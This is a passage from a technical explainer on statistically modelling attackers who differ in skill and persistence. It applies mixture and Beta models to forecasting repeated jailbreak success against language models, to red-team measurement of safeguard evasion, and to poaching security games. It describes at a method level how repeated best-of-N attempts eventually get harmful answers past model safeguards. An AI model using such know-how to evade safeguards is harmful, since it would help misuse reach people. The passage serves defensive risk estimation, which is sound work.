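Players also moved between groups. When the researchers recalculated mobility for each block of ten choices, the low-mobility group grew as the game went on and the high-mobility group shrank. Attacks on the best station became more common overall, but their share barely changed within the low- and high-mobility groups, so much of the improvement came from people changing groups. A mixture model with three fixed types would not capture this, because it would assign a single type for the whole game to a player who explored for 20 choices and then settled on the best station.

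### Repeated poaching games

Other experiments tested models by building defences from them and observing how people attacked those defences. In *A Game of Thrones*, by Kar, Fang and colleagues, participants played poachers placing a snare in a park of 25 cells, nine of which had a ranger at any time. They could see the reward, the penalty and the probability of a ranger for every cell. The same people played five rounds over several weeks. Each model had its own group, with 42 to 49 players in the first round and an average of 38 who completed all five.

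In the first round, every group faced the Maximin plan, which makes the defender's worst result as good as possible and requires no model of the attackers. The researchers then fitted each model to the attacks so far and used it to plan the next round. All the models were variants of quantal response with a weighted sum of features such as ranger coverage and animal density. One used a single set of weights for all attackers, and another had separate weights estimated from each attack. A third was used to plan for the worst case among all its estimated sets of weights. The researchers' own model, SHARP, used one set of weights but made a kind of target more attractive after successful attacks on it and less attractive after failures.

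Over the five rounds combined, the model with separate weights did worst on both animal layouts where the paper compares it with the others. This is surprising if attackers differ, but each player made only one attack per round, and a single choice gives very little information about several weights. The model with one set of weights also began badly. In the second round on one layout, the defender scored −5.26 with it, compared with −0.18 for Maximin and −0.10 for SHARP. It improved as the data grew and beat Maximin in later rounds, but on the other layout it took all five rounds to make up its early losses.

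SHARP did best from the second round on. Players attacked a similar target next 75% of the time after a success and 52% of the time after a failure, a difference the other models did not account for. Here, modelling how attackers respond to experience improved a pooled model more than giving each attack its own weights did. SHARP's creators ran the comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing. *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016) extends the work to wildlife security experts at a national park in Indonesia and also reports that SHARP did better.

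The way researchers estimate the weights also matters. In *Learning Bounded Rationality Models of the Adversary in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, Kar, Fang and colleagues used six datasets from the experiment to compare two forms of Bayesian updating with maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood, the method used in the original games, picks the weights that make the observed attacks most probable. The form of updating that allowed for a mixed population predicted attacks significantly better than maximum likelihood on four datasets in round two, and about equally well in other rounds. The form that treated all attacks as coming from one attacker did significantly better than maximum likelihood on two datasets in round two and four in round three. Neither assumption about the population was clearly better, and the researchers didn't test either form by building a defence from it.

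### When a pooled model is enough

A pooled model is often enough to forecast totals, as long as the mix of attackers stays the same. It also suits decisions that affect everyone equally, such as how many people to employ to review successful attacks.

Pooling can also give better predictions for individuals when their records are short. A persistent attacker in the invented population has a true success rate of 1%. An estimate from that attacker's own 20 attempts is typically wrong by about 2.2 percentage points, while the pooled rate of 2.6% is wrong by 1.6. For an expert with 100 attempts, the individual estimate is better, typically wrong by 3 points compared with 7.4 for the pooled rate. A test that correctly finds differences between attackers therefore doesn't show that the defender has enough data to model them separately.

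Where records don't identify attackers, a pooled model may be the only practical choice, but it doesn't have to be simple. Sinha and colleagues used 655 poaching attacks from Uganda, recorded by grid cell, to compare the weighted-sum model with a more flexible one that assumes only that small changes in patrols cause small changes in attacks. The flexible model reduced their measure of error in predicting the number of attacks per cell from 2.9 to 2.15. It did worse than the weighted-sum model on the smaller and cleaner data from the online poaching game, which had 16 patrol plans and about 40 attacks for each. The flexible model's advantage in Uganda shows that the weighted-sum model failed to capture something about how poachers respond to patrols, but not whether the poachers differed from each other, because the data are counts of attacks per cell and don't identify who set each snare.

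## Forecasting success over repeated attempts

For the invented population of 1,000 attackers, the pooled success rate correctly predicts about 120 successful attempts, but it is much worse at predicting how many attackers succeed at least once. A defender needs that second number when a single success is enough to do harm, such as when an attacker wants one set of instructions for a weapon.

### Why an average rate misleads

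Suppose an attacker has a per-attempt success rate of p, and each attempt is independent of the others. The probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If rates differ between attackers, the share who succeed at least once is

1 − E[(1 − p)^n],

where E is the average over attackers. A pooled model averages the rates first and gets 1 − (1 − p̄)^n, where p̄ is the average rate.

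For example, suppose half of the attackers never succeed and the other half succeed on 20% of attempts, so the average rate is 10%. After ten attempts each, the pooled formula predicts that 65% of them have succeeded. The true figure is 45%, because 89% of the skilled half have succeeded and nobody else has. Both calculations give an average of one success per attacker, but the skilled attackers average two each, and repeat successes don't add to the number of attackers who have succeeded.

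When everyone makes the same number of attempts, the pooled forecast is never too low. As p rises, (1 − p)^n falls steeply at first and then levels off. By Jensen's inequality, the average height of such a curve at several points is at least its height at their average. When success rates differ, more attackers therefore fail every attempt than the pooled formula predicts. The pooled forecast and the true figure agree for one attempt, and for two attempts they differ by exactly the variance of the success rates. In the example, the pooled formula gives 19% and the true figure is 18%, a gap of one percentage point.

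The 19% would be correct if each of the two attempts came from a new attacker chosen at random. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction. It uses the average rate when each prompt targets a randomly chosen harmful request, and a different formula when an attacker repeatedly targets the same one.

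The next table applies both calculations to the invented population, using each group's true number of attempts.

| Group | Attackers | Attempts each | Attackers with a success, pooled rate | Attackers with a success, true rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 900 | 2 | 46 | 2 |
| Persistent | 90 | 20 | 37 | 16 |
| Expert | 10 | 100 | 9 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | | 92 | 28 |

The pooled rate spreads the 120 successes over 92 people, when 28 people have about four each. A provider that used this rate to plan investigations of every successful attacker would prepare for more than three times as many cases as it needed to. It would also expect half of the successful attackers to be casual, when only about two of the 28 are.

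These attackers make different numbers of attempts, so the rule that pooling never gives too low a forecast no longer applies. The error depends on how the defender calculates the average. If the defender uses the per-person average of 0.28% instead of the pooled rate of 2.6%, the forecast is 12 successful attackers and 13 successful attempts, which is far too low because it doesn't account for the most skilled attackers also trying most often.

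### A continuous range of success rates

A defender rarely knows that there are exactly three groups. A common alternative is to assume that success rates follow a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. The density at rate p is proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1), and the average rate is α/(α + β). Of two Beta distributions with the same average, the one with the smaller α has more attackers with rates close to zero and a few with much higher rates.

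The share of attackers who are still unsuccessful after N attempts is

[β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)].

When α = 1, each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, leaving β/(β + N). With Beta(1, 99), the average success rate is 1% and the share still unsuccessful after N attempts is 99/(99 + N). The next table compares this population with one in which everyone has a success rate of exactly 1%.

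| Attempts each | Have succeeded, everyone at 1% | Have succeeded, Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 91% |

After ten attempts each, the two populations look almost the same. A defender who recorded only whether each person had succeeded would need data on more than 20,000 attackers to tell the populations apart with much confidence. After 1,000 attempts each, 9% of the varied population have still not succeeded, compared with 0.004% of the uniform one. Reaching 99% success takes 459 attempts per person in the uniform population and 9,801 in the varied one.

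### The falling success rate among those still trying

In the Beta model, attackers who have failed k times without a success have an average success rate of α/(α + β + k) on their next attempt. For Beta(1, 99) this is 1% on the first attempt, 0.5% after 100 failures and 0.1% after 900. No attacker has become worse. The skilled ones tend to succeed early and leave the group, so the people who remain are increasingly those with low rates. (The same formula lets a defender revise an estimate of one attacker's rate.)

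Attackers who give up can instead raise the average success rate. Suppose each attacker in the invented population has a constant success rate and stops at their first success. The average is 0.28% on the first attempt and rises to 1.8% on the third, because the casual attackers have left. It then falls to 1.2% by the twentieth attempt as experts succeed and stop. On the twenty-first it jumps to 10%, because only experts make that many attempts.

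Learning and discouragement can produce similar patterns. If a provider knows only when each attacker first succeeded, it can't distinguish a population whose success rates follow Beta(1, 99) from one of identical attackers who become discouraged, so that each one's success rate falls to 1/(100 + k) after k failures. Both populations produce the same distribution of first successes, so more data of this kind won't help.

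Comparing the first and second halves of each person's record also doesn't help when attackers stop at their first success. Their only success is then always their last attempt, so even people with constant success rates appear to learn. The provider needs data on attackers who continued after succeeding, or who moved on to a second goal of similar difficulty.

Each explanation implies a different result when attackers pursue a second goal. If attackers differ but don't change, those who succeeded quickly the first time should tend to do so again. Under Beta(1, 99), someone who succeeded on the first attempt has an expected success rate of about 2% per attempt on the second goal, compared with 1% for someone who needed 101 attempts. If everyone is equally skilled and recovers their confidence after a success, those who were quick and those who were slow the first time should do equally well.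 If attackers learn, they should generally need fewer attempts the second time, including those who were slow at first. A change in the defence could also explain a fall in success rates, but it would affect everyone from the same date, however many attempts they had made.

### Attackers who almost never succeed

After many attempts, the share of people still unsuccessful depends almost entirely on those with the lowest success rates. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied the equivalent problem for harmful requests in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They reanalysed earlier experiments in which researchers repeatedly tried to get language models to answer 159 requests from HarmBench, a set of test cases for harmful behaviour. For each request, the probability that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as it does when the success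 rate is constant. But for most models, the average of this probability over all requests fell much more slowly, following a power law.

Under a power law, every tenfold increase in attempts divides the unsuccessful share by the same factor. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of success rates p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, the unsuccessful share falls in proportion to N^(−b) once the number of attempts, N, is large. They also prove that, under mild conditions, a power law implies a density of this form near zero. For a Beta distribution, b is α. A tenfold increase in attempts therefore reduces the unsuccessful share to 10% of its previous value if α = 1, but only to 63% if α = 0.2.

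One of the models, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law. The overall success rate against it rose faster, and it eventually answered every request. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that too few requests had success rates near zero to slow the rise.

The lowest success rates are the hardest to measure. An attacker with a rate of 0.1% has a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row, and one with a rate of 0.01% has a 99% chance. After 100 failures the two look almost identical, but over 10,000 attempts the first would almost certainly succeed at least once, while the second would have only a 63% chance.

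A simple way to forecast beyond the data is to plot the unsuccessful share against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) explains several problems with this. The points on the plot come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some points are more precise than others. The fit may also include points from too early in the curve. Suppose the unsuccessful share after N attempts is 0.9/N + 0.1/N^0.2. Extending a line through the values at one and ten attempts gives an unsuccessful share of 0.4% after 1,000, but the correct figure is 2.6%, because the second term is small at first but dominates later.

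The alternative is to estimate the distribution of success rates and calculate the forecast from it. In simulations where Schaeffer and colleagues knew the true power law, this method reduced the relative error in the estimated exponent by roughly a factor of ten. When they used all the available data from the real experiments, the two methods gave similar exponents.

### Forecasting from a small sample

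Feng and colleagues developed a forecasting method based on the Beta distribution, which they call SABER. They make n attempts at each harmful query and count the successes. They then choose the α and β that make those counts most probable. Finally, they predict the share of queries still unsuccessful after a larger number of attempts, N, as

(share unsuccessful after n) × (n/N)^α.

They tested it on 159 HarmBench queries, with three automated attack methods, two language models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges of whether an attack had worked. For each of the 12 combinations they ran 10,000 attempts per query, which gave them a reliable figure for the share of queries that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. They then tried to predict it from only 100 attempts per query. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but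 its abstract and results table both give 1.66.)

The baseline had an average error of 12.04 points. It estimated a separate success rate for each query from the same 100 attempts, so it gave queries with no successes a rate of zero and predicted that they would never succeed. In one combination, 75.2% of queries had succeeded after 1,000 attempts. The baseline predicted 63.4% and SABER predicted 74.3%.

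Feng and colleagues did not test a single pooled rate, but their fitted parameters show that it would have predicted poorly. For the same combination, α was 0.16 and β was 0.44, which implies an average success rate of about 27%. At that rate, the pooled formula predicts that 99.8% of queries will have succeeded after 20 attempts, but about a quarter were still unsuccessful after 1,000.

The average rate can also be misleading when comparing two attack methods. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than another on a single attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

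In all these experiments, success rates vary between harmful queries, not between attackers. Applying SABER to a population of attackers means also assuming that their success rates follow a Beta distribution and stay constant over repeated attempts. These assumptions may not hold, because people can change their methods, copy each other or give up.

Giving up is a particular problem because it may depend on skill. Feng and colleagues tested SABER with unequal numbers of attempts, giving each query a random number that averaged 50. Forecasts for 200 attempts were within six percentage points of the correct figure in all six combinations they report. But the number of attempts was unrelated to how easy a query was. In the invented population, by contrast, the attackers with the most attempts also have the highest success rates. Fitting one Beta distribution to such records doesn't show how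 the casual attackers would do if they made 100 attempts.

Low success rates can also make the short formula inaccurate. For Beta(1, 99), 49.7% of attackers are still unsuccessful after 100 attempts, and the formula predicts 5.0% after 1,000 when the correct figure is 9.0%. The formula works well only when n and N are both large compared with β. In the HarmBench experiments β was at most about 16, but it would be much larger for a population in which most people rarely succeed. Feng and colleagues provide a correction that replaces N with N + β + (α − 1)/2. Applying it to both n and N gives exactly 9.0% here, but the defender then also needs a good estimate of β.

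### When a Beta distribution doesn't fit

The Beta distribution passed a statistical check in nine of Feng and colleagues' 12 combinations. In the other three, too many queries seemed to have success rates near 0 or 1, which the researchers take as a sign that the rates form two clusters instead of one.

The invented population shows how large the resulting error can be. Its success rates have the same average and variance as a Beta distribution with α of about 0.07 and β of about 26. If all 1,000 attackers made 1,000 attempts each, this distribution would predict that 24% of them would succeed at least once. In fact, 67% would, because even the casual attackers, who succeed on 0.1% of attempts, each have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The Beta distribution puts many of their success rates much closer to zero.

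Some attackers may have no chance of succeeding. A Beta distribution with positive parameters doesn't allow for this, and predicts that everyone will succeed eventually. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share π of queries with a success rate of exactly zero, so that the forecast levels off at 1 − π. However, π is hard to estimate because a rate of zero and a rate of one in a million look the same in almost any set of records.

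### Errors that grow with the number of attempts

All these forecasts assume an attacker's attempts are independent. Sending the same request 100 times to a model that always gives the same answer is only one attempt. Attempts can also fail together for technical reasons. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), four language models each attacked the same system 100 times, trying to exploit three services. One, a Claude model, exploited all three in 61 runs and none in 31. Those 31 failures were mostly due to errors in the connection to the model. Its overall success rate was 64% per service, so if the three results in a run had been independent, it would have failed on all three in fewer than 5% of runs.

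Errors in judging success accumulate in the same way. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out that if a judge wrongly counts a share f of failures as successes and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K failed attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^K. If f is 1%, an attacker who fails 100 times has a 63% chance of being recorded as successful.

The effect is worse for long forecasts, because false successes make the attackers with the lowest success rates look as if they have succeeded. In the Beta(1, 99) population, 9% of attackers are still unsuccessful after 1,000 attempts. With a 1% rate of false successes, the records would show almost every attacker as having succeeded. A provider can limit this error by having a person check each attacker's first recorded success, and continue to the next one if the first is false.

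### The most successful queries

A provider may also want to know whether any of the very many queries it receives will produce a particular harmful answer. This depends mainly on the highest success rates, not the lowest. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the probability of at least one harmful answer from a set of queries as

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n),

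where p_i is the probability that query i produces such an answer. For a fixed set of queries, differences in these probabilities increase the risk. Two queries with probabilities of 0 and 20% have a 20% chance of at least one success, compared with 19% for two queries at 10%. This is the opposite of what happens when each attacker keeps trying at a constant rate.

Jones and colleagues estimate the highest probabilities in a large set of queries from a much smaller set. They transform the probabilities so that the top end of the distribution should be roughly a straight line, fit a line to the ten highest values in the sample, and extend it. To test this, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value 86% of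 the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may still be enough to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a hundred. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which is quicker to calculate than the probability of any useful answer. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later queries come from the same distribution as the sample and that attackers don't adapt.

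A provider might try the same approach with attackers, using the highest success rates in a sample to forecast the highest in a larger population. This would work badly if the experts are a separate group. A random sample of 100 people from the invented population has one expert on average, but about 35% of the time it has none. The highest success rate in a sample without experts would be 1%, and extrapolating from that rate would give no reason to expect a group at 10%.

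### Combining skill with effort

Forecasts of harm need to account for how long attackers are willing to keep trying. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could include this in a safety case, a structured argument that the risk from a system is below a stated level. The paper considers people with little relevant expertise and less than $30,000 who try to cause large-scale harm. It defines an attempt as a project lasting more than two weeks, which may include many attempted jailbreaks.

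Their calculation starts with a time-cost curve, p(t), which gives the probability that a project succeeds if someone spends time t on it. The developer also estimates a distribution of effort, f(t), describing how long people are willing to spend. The expected yearly harm is

(projects per year) × (damage per success) × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The integral is the average probability of success, weighted by how many people spend each amount of time. The developer calculates this harm once with the protected AI assistant available and once with no assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds.

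To measure the effect of the safeguards, a red team tries to get a set of harmful requests past them. This produces a safeguard evasion cost curve, which relates the time each member spends evading the safeguards to the number of requests the assistant fulfils. The developer adds this time to the time-cost curve for an unprotected assistant. Suppose a project needs 200 requests, which would take 20 days without safeguards, and evading the safeguards takes another 40 days. Someone would then need 60 days to reach the probability of success they would otherwise have reached in 20. The safeguards reduce the risk because some people give up before then.

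Account bans also count as lost time. During the main test, the developer tells red team members when they would have been banned and adds to their recorded time instead of closing their accounts. A separate team finds out how long it takes to get a new account.

The distribution of effort also affects how quickly the risk rises if the safeguards fail. Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden release of a jailbreak that works on every request. Because projects take time, the risk in their example takes three months to cross the developer's limit, so a developer who responds within a month can keep it below that limit. The simulation assumes that the release doesn't encourage more people to start projects. They describe the whole calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

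The formula has no separate term for a link between skill and effort, so it accounts for one only if the developer estimates p(t) as the success rate of people who would choose to spend time t. If experts instead estimate what an average person would achieve in that time, the forecast omits the link.

For example, suppose half the people are skilled and have a 2% chance of success after one month and an 11% chance after three. The others have no chance after one month and a 1% chance after three. Half of all projects last one month and half last three. If skill and effort are unrelated, the average chance of success is 3.5%. If all the skilled people persist for three months and the others stop after one, it is 5.5%. If the skilled people stop after one month and the others persist for three, it is 1.5%. All three cases have the same time-cost curve for an average person and the same distribution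 of effort.

The safety case includes a margin for error by requiring red team members to be more competent, on average, than the people they represent. This may not be enough if a few exceptional attackers create most of the risk. A red team with a 1% success rate per attempt would succeed more than three times as often as the average person in the invented population, but only a tenth as often as the experts. It would be safer to estimate separate curves for success and effort in each skill group and then add up the risks.

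## Dividing attackers into types

A defender who wants separate forecasts for different groups of attackers must first define the groups. Experts can list the types, or the defender can use a statistical method to find them in past records. The defender can also model attackers as varying continuously instead of dividing them into types.

### Types specified by experts

The idea of types comes from game theory. Albrecht and Stone trace it to John Harsanyi, who in 1967 studied games in which players are unsure of each other's types and hold beliefs about them. Such types often differ only in their objectives. An expert states how much each type values each outcome, and the defender predicts each type's behaviour by assuming that attackers are more likely to choose options that are better for them. For example, an expert might decide that one type of person values only rude jokes and another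 values only weapon instructions. If a provider then stops refusing rude jokes, the model predicts that the first type will stop attempting jailbreaks and the second will continue. This method needs no attack records, but any mistake about what people want affects every prediction.

Experts can also define types by ability. *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) does this for a web application that keeps switching between programming languages and databases so that attackers' knowledge of it goes out of date. The paper describes each type by a name, a set of expertise scores from 0 to 10, and a probability.

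| Name | Expertise | Probability | Available attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script kiddie | PHP 4, MySQL 4 | 0.15 | 34 |
| Database hacker | MySQL 10, PostgreSQL 8 | 0.35 | 269 |
| Mainstream hacker | Python 4, PHP 6, MySQL 5 | 0.50 | 48 |

The attacks come from a public database of software vulnerabilities. A type can use an attack if it has expertise in an affected technology and its expertise score is at least as high as the attack's exploitability score. Sengupta and colleagues say that a higher exploitability score means a harder attack. However, by their description, two of the three ratings that make up the score are higher for easier attacks, such as those that don't require an account. The rule may therefore leave some of the easiest attacks off the script kiddie's list. Mistakes like this are hard to notice without attack records to compare with the list.

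The probabilities are also a matter of judgement. To measure the effect of errors, Sengupta and colleagues changed each type's probability by up to 100% in either direction and compared their planned defence with the best defence for the new probabilities. Errors about the two more common types made no difference, because those attackers would have used the same attacks anyway. Underestimating the script kiddie, the rarest type, led to large losses, up to 2.35 times the size of the best achievable result.

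Records of successful attacks can replace some of this guesswork. In *A Factored MDP Approach to Moving Target Defense* (Bose, Paruchuri and Kumar, 2024), experts still say what each type can do, but the defender estimates each type's share of attempts by dividing its number of successes by its success rate. In the invented population of 1,000 attackers, the expected successes are 1.8, 18 and 100, which give 1,800, 1,800 and 1,000 attempts. To get shares of attackers, the defender must also divide each type's attempts by the number each attacker makes. The estimate for casual attackers is very uncertain, because each additional success adds 1,000 attempts to it and there is a 17% chance of seeing no casual successes.

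An expert's list of attacker types probably fails most often by leaving somebody out. Bose and colleagues include an "unknown" type for attackers who don't match any description. An incomplete list can still be useful. Albrecht and Stone describe an experiment with a simulated pursuit game in which a planner did well even when the other players' true types were missing from its list, as long as the list included sufficiently similar types. This result is less reassuring for security, because attackers have a reason to look for behaviour that the defender hasn't anticipated.

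### Fitting types to success counts

With records of each attacker's attempts and successes, a defender can estimate the types instead. The obvious method, calculating each attacker's success rate and looking for clusters, works badly when the records are short. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) describes a simple estimator of this kind, which uses the individual rates in place of the true distribution. In the invented population, about 97% of attackers would have a rate of zero, including most of the persistent ones. One or two lucky casual attackers would have succeeded on one of their two attempts, and their 50% success rate would make them look far more skilled than the experts.

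A mixture model avoids this problem by accounting for the number of attempts behind each rate. The usual way to fit one is the expectation-maximisation algorithm. The defender chooses the number of types and guesses a share π_k and a success rate p_k for each, then alternates between two steps.

In the expectation step, the defender calculates the probability that each attacker belongs to each type. For attacker i, with s_i successes in n_i attempts, the probability of type k is

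r_ik = π_k p_k^(s_i) (1 − p_k)^(n_i − s_i) / Σ_j π_j p_j^(s_i) (1 − p_j)^(n_i − s_i).

In the maximisation step, the defender uses these probabilities to update the shares and success rates. With N attackers in total, the new values are

π_k = Σ_i r_ik / N and p_k = Σ_i r_ik s_i / Σ_i r_ik n_i.

An attacker who is 90% likely to belong to a type contributes 90% of their attempts and successes to that type's rate. The defender repeats the two steps until the values stop changing.

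The five attackers in the earlier test made 20 attempts each and succeeded 0, 0, 1, 1 and 8 times. Suppose the defender starts by assuming two equally common types, with success rates of 5% and 30%. In the first expectation step, the chance of belonging to the more skilled type is 0.2% for each attacker with no successes, 1.8% for each with one, and more than 99.9% for the one with eight. After the maximisation step, the skilled type makes up an estimated 21% of attackers and has a success rate of 39%, while the other type's rate is 2.5%. A second round changes the skilled type's share to 20% and its success rate to 40%, and further rounds change almost nothing.

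The result depends on the starting values. If both types start with a success rate of 10%, every attacker is equally likely to belong to either, and the maximisation step returns 10% for both, however often the defender repeats it. Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter (2018), in *Mixtures of Experts Models*, warn that the algorithm can stop at a point that is better only than those nearby, or at one that is not even that good. The usual precaution is to run the algorithm from many starting points and keep the result with the highest likelihood, which is the probability the fitted model gives to the records.

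Gormley and Frühwirth-Schnatter also explain how to let the shares depend on other information. A provider could use this to estimate whether experts are more common among new accounts than old ones. In their example, a simulated dataset of 200 people, men had about 16 times the odds of women of belonging to one of the two clusters. Including gender in the model didn't move anyone to a different cluster, but it let them estimate the relationship and its uncertainty.

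### How many attempts each attacker must make

Observing more attackers doesn't make up for observing too few attempts by each one. Suppose half of a population never succeeds and the other half succeeds on 20% of attempts. If each attacker makes two attempts, 82% will have no successes, 16% will have one and 2% will have two. The percentages are the same for a population in which four-fifths succeed on 5% of attempts and one-fifth on 30%. The two populations can't be distinguished, however many attackers are observed, unless some make a third attempt. If all of them did, 0.4% of the first population and 0.55% of the second would succeed all three times.

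*On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* (2015) gives the general rule, which dates from 1964. To identify m types from success counts, each attacker must make at least 2m − 1 attempts, so two types require three attempts and three types require five. In the invented population, 90% of attackers make only two. The longer records of other attackers don't help much with this group, because those attackers have different success rates.

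The rule assumes that all attackers of the same type have exactly the same success rate. If rates also vary within types by an unknown amount, more data is needed even with only two types. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) shows that four attempts are then not always enough, and that five are enough in almost all cases.

The study is about language models that repeatedly judge whether an answer is correct, but the mathematics is the same, with answers in place of attackers and judgements in place of attempts. A two-type model that ignored variation within types was badly overconfident. In all 42 settings, its 95% interval for the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers missed the rate calculated from human labels. Allowing for the variation raised coverage to 90% on the half of the benchmark with equal numbers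 of right and wrong answers. Attackers of the same type are also unlikely to be identical, so the simpler model would probably be similarly overconfident about them.

If the true type of some attackers is known, only two attempts per attacker are needed. A provider could get these labels by investigating a sample of accounts. However, Zhang and Martinez's proof assumes that, among attackers with the same other recorded information, the choice of whom to label doesn't depend on true type or success count. Investigators usually violate this assumption by starting with the accounts that look most dangerous.

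### Letting attackers vary continuously

Yang and colleagues did without a list of types in their work on poaching. They used the subjective utility quantal response model, in which the value of target i to a poacher is

SU_i = ω_1 x_i + ω_2 R_i + ω_3 P_i,

where x_i, R_i and P_i are again the probability of a guard, the reward and the penalty. SU_i replaces λU_i in the quantal response formula. The three weights describe how much a person cares about guards, rewards and penalties.

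Suppose cell A has a reward of 8 and a 50% chance of being guarded, and cell B has a reward of 4 and a 10% chance. The penalties are equal, and two poachers both give rewards a weight of 0.5. A cautious poacher, who gives the chance of guards a weight of −10, chooses A 12% of the time. A bold one, who gives it a weight of −2, chooses A 77% of the time.

To see how much the weights vary, Yang and colleagues used data from about 760 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who each played 25 to 30 games. They estimated each person's weights separately and found that the estimates of each weight were roughly normally distributed. On choices not used in the fitting, the individual weights gave the observed choice about 1.7 times the probability that a single set of weights did. This is good evidence that people differed, but the test didn't compare a normal distribution with a short list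 of types. Some of the spread also comes from estimating three weights from so few choices, so the fitted distribution is probably too wide.

Real poaching records require another step, because most snares can't be traced to anyone. Yang and colleagues estimate weights for each captured poacher, then sample possible poachers from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of those weights. They adjust how much each sampled poacher counts so that the predicted pattern of attacks matches the anonymous records as closely as possible, but they limit how far each poacher's share can move from its starting value. Captures were random in their simulations, but the poachers whom rangers catch in a real park may be less careful than the others. The limit on the adjustment would then preserve part of that bias.

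A continuous distribution needs an assumed shape. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) explains that success counts may not be enough to identify a distribution of unrestricted shape, so researchers commonly assume either a finite list of types or a standard curve such as the Beta distribution. A standard curve typically fails by hiding a separate group. For example, a normal distribution has a single peak and few people far from it, so a small cluster of experts would only make the curve slightly wider. It also extends without limit in both directions, so it always includes a few poachers who are attracted to guards.

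### Types that match no real groups

A model that divides attackers into types can also fit perfectly when the population has no distinct groups. Suppose attackers' success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, and each attacker makes three attempts. A model with two equally common types, with success rates of about 4.2% and 15.8%, gives exactly the same probabilities of zero, one, two and three successes, even though as many attackers have a success rate near 10% as near either of those two rates.

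If each attacker makes five attempts, a large enough dataset will show that a model with two types doesn't fit. A model with three types then fits perfectly, with success rates of about 2.3%, 10% and 17.7%. The middle type appears because the records are longer, not because the defender has discovered a new group of attackers.

Much longer records would reveal the mistake. With 200 attempts each, most people's observed success rates would be within two or three percentage points of their true rates. If there were really two types at 4.2% and 15.8%, few people would have an observed rate near 10%.

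Medical researchers have the same problem when they group patients or adolescents by how they change over time. *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models* distinguishes between using growth mixture models to find real subgroups and using them to approximate an oddly shaped distribution. Only the first use justifies interpreting the groups, but researchers choose the number of groups with the same statistics in both cases.

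Researchers disagree about how often this goes wrong. Mésidor, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Does group-based trajectory modeling estimate spurious trajectories?*, simulated six plausible scenarios and concluded that this popular method can produce spurious groups in some circumstances. *Latent class analysis was accurate but sensitive in data simulations* suggests that earlier warnings may have been overstated, but agrees that a standard criterion sometimes selects more groups than are useful.

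Artificial groups can still improve predictions. In the even spread of success rates, a person who has succeeded on all three attempts probably has a high rate, and the two-type model correctly predicts this. The danger is treating the types as real kinds of people. A provider that closely monitored everyone in the "skilled" type would treat people with success rates of 9.9% and 10.1% very differently for no good reason.

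### Choosing the number of types

Adding a type never lowers the best achievable likelihood on the data used for fitting, so the defender needs another way to choose the number of types. The most direct way is to repeat the earlier test on new attackers for models with one, two, three or more types. The defender can stop adding types when the probability a model gives to the new attackers' records (the held-out likelihood) no longer clearly improves.

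A quicker alternative is the Bayesian information criterion, which is standard in the medical studies above. It equals −2 ln L + q ln N, where L is the likelihood, q is the number of parameters and N is the number of attackers. The preferred model is the one with the lowest value. Each extra type adds two parameters, a share and a success rate, so with 1,000 attackers it has to raise ln L by at least 6.9.

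Neither method shows whether the types depend on a few unusual people. To check, the defender can resample the attackers with replacement and refit the model many times. The algorithm may return the types in a different order each time, so they have to be matched by their success rates. In the example with five attackers, the skilled type disappears from the 33% of samples that leave out the person with eight successes, so that one person is not enough to establish a type.

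Kar studied participants in an online game who watched rangers' patrols and repeatedly reported where they thought the rangers were likely to go. He found four groups that revised their beliefs in different ways, and a model based on these groups predicted beliefs in new data better than the other models he compared. This supports using the groups to predict behaviour in that game, whether or not people really fall into four types.

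The defender should also ask whether two types call for different responses. Suppose that reviewing an account in the invented population prevents all of that attacker's successes, and that a review costs as much as one success. Experts average ten successes each, so they are worth reviewing. Persistent attackers average 0.2 and casual ones 0.002, so neither group is worth reviewing, and merging them into one type wouldn't change which accounts the defender reviews.

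Merging the persistent attackers with the experts would be a serious mistake. The combined type averages 1.2 successes per attacker, so the defender would review all 100 members and prevent 118 successes at a cost equivalent to 100 successes. Reviewing only the ten experts prevents 100 successes at a cost equivalent to 10.

### Features for grouping people who misuse language models

For misuse of language models, the most useful features are probably aim, skill, persistence and reaction to refusal.

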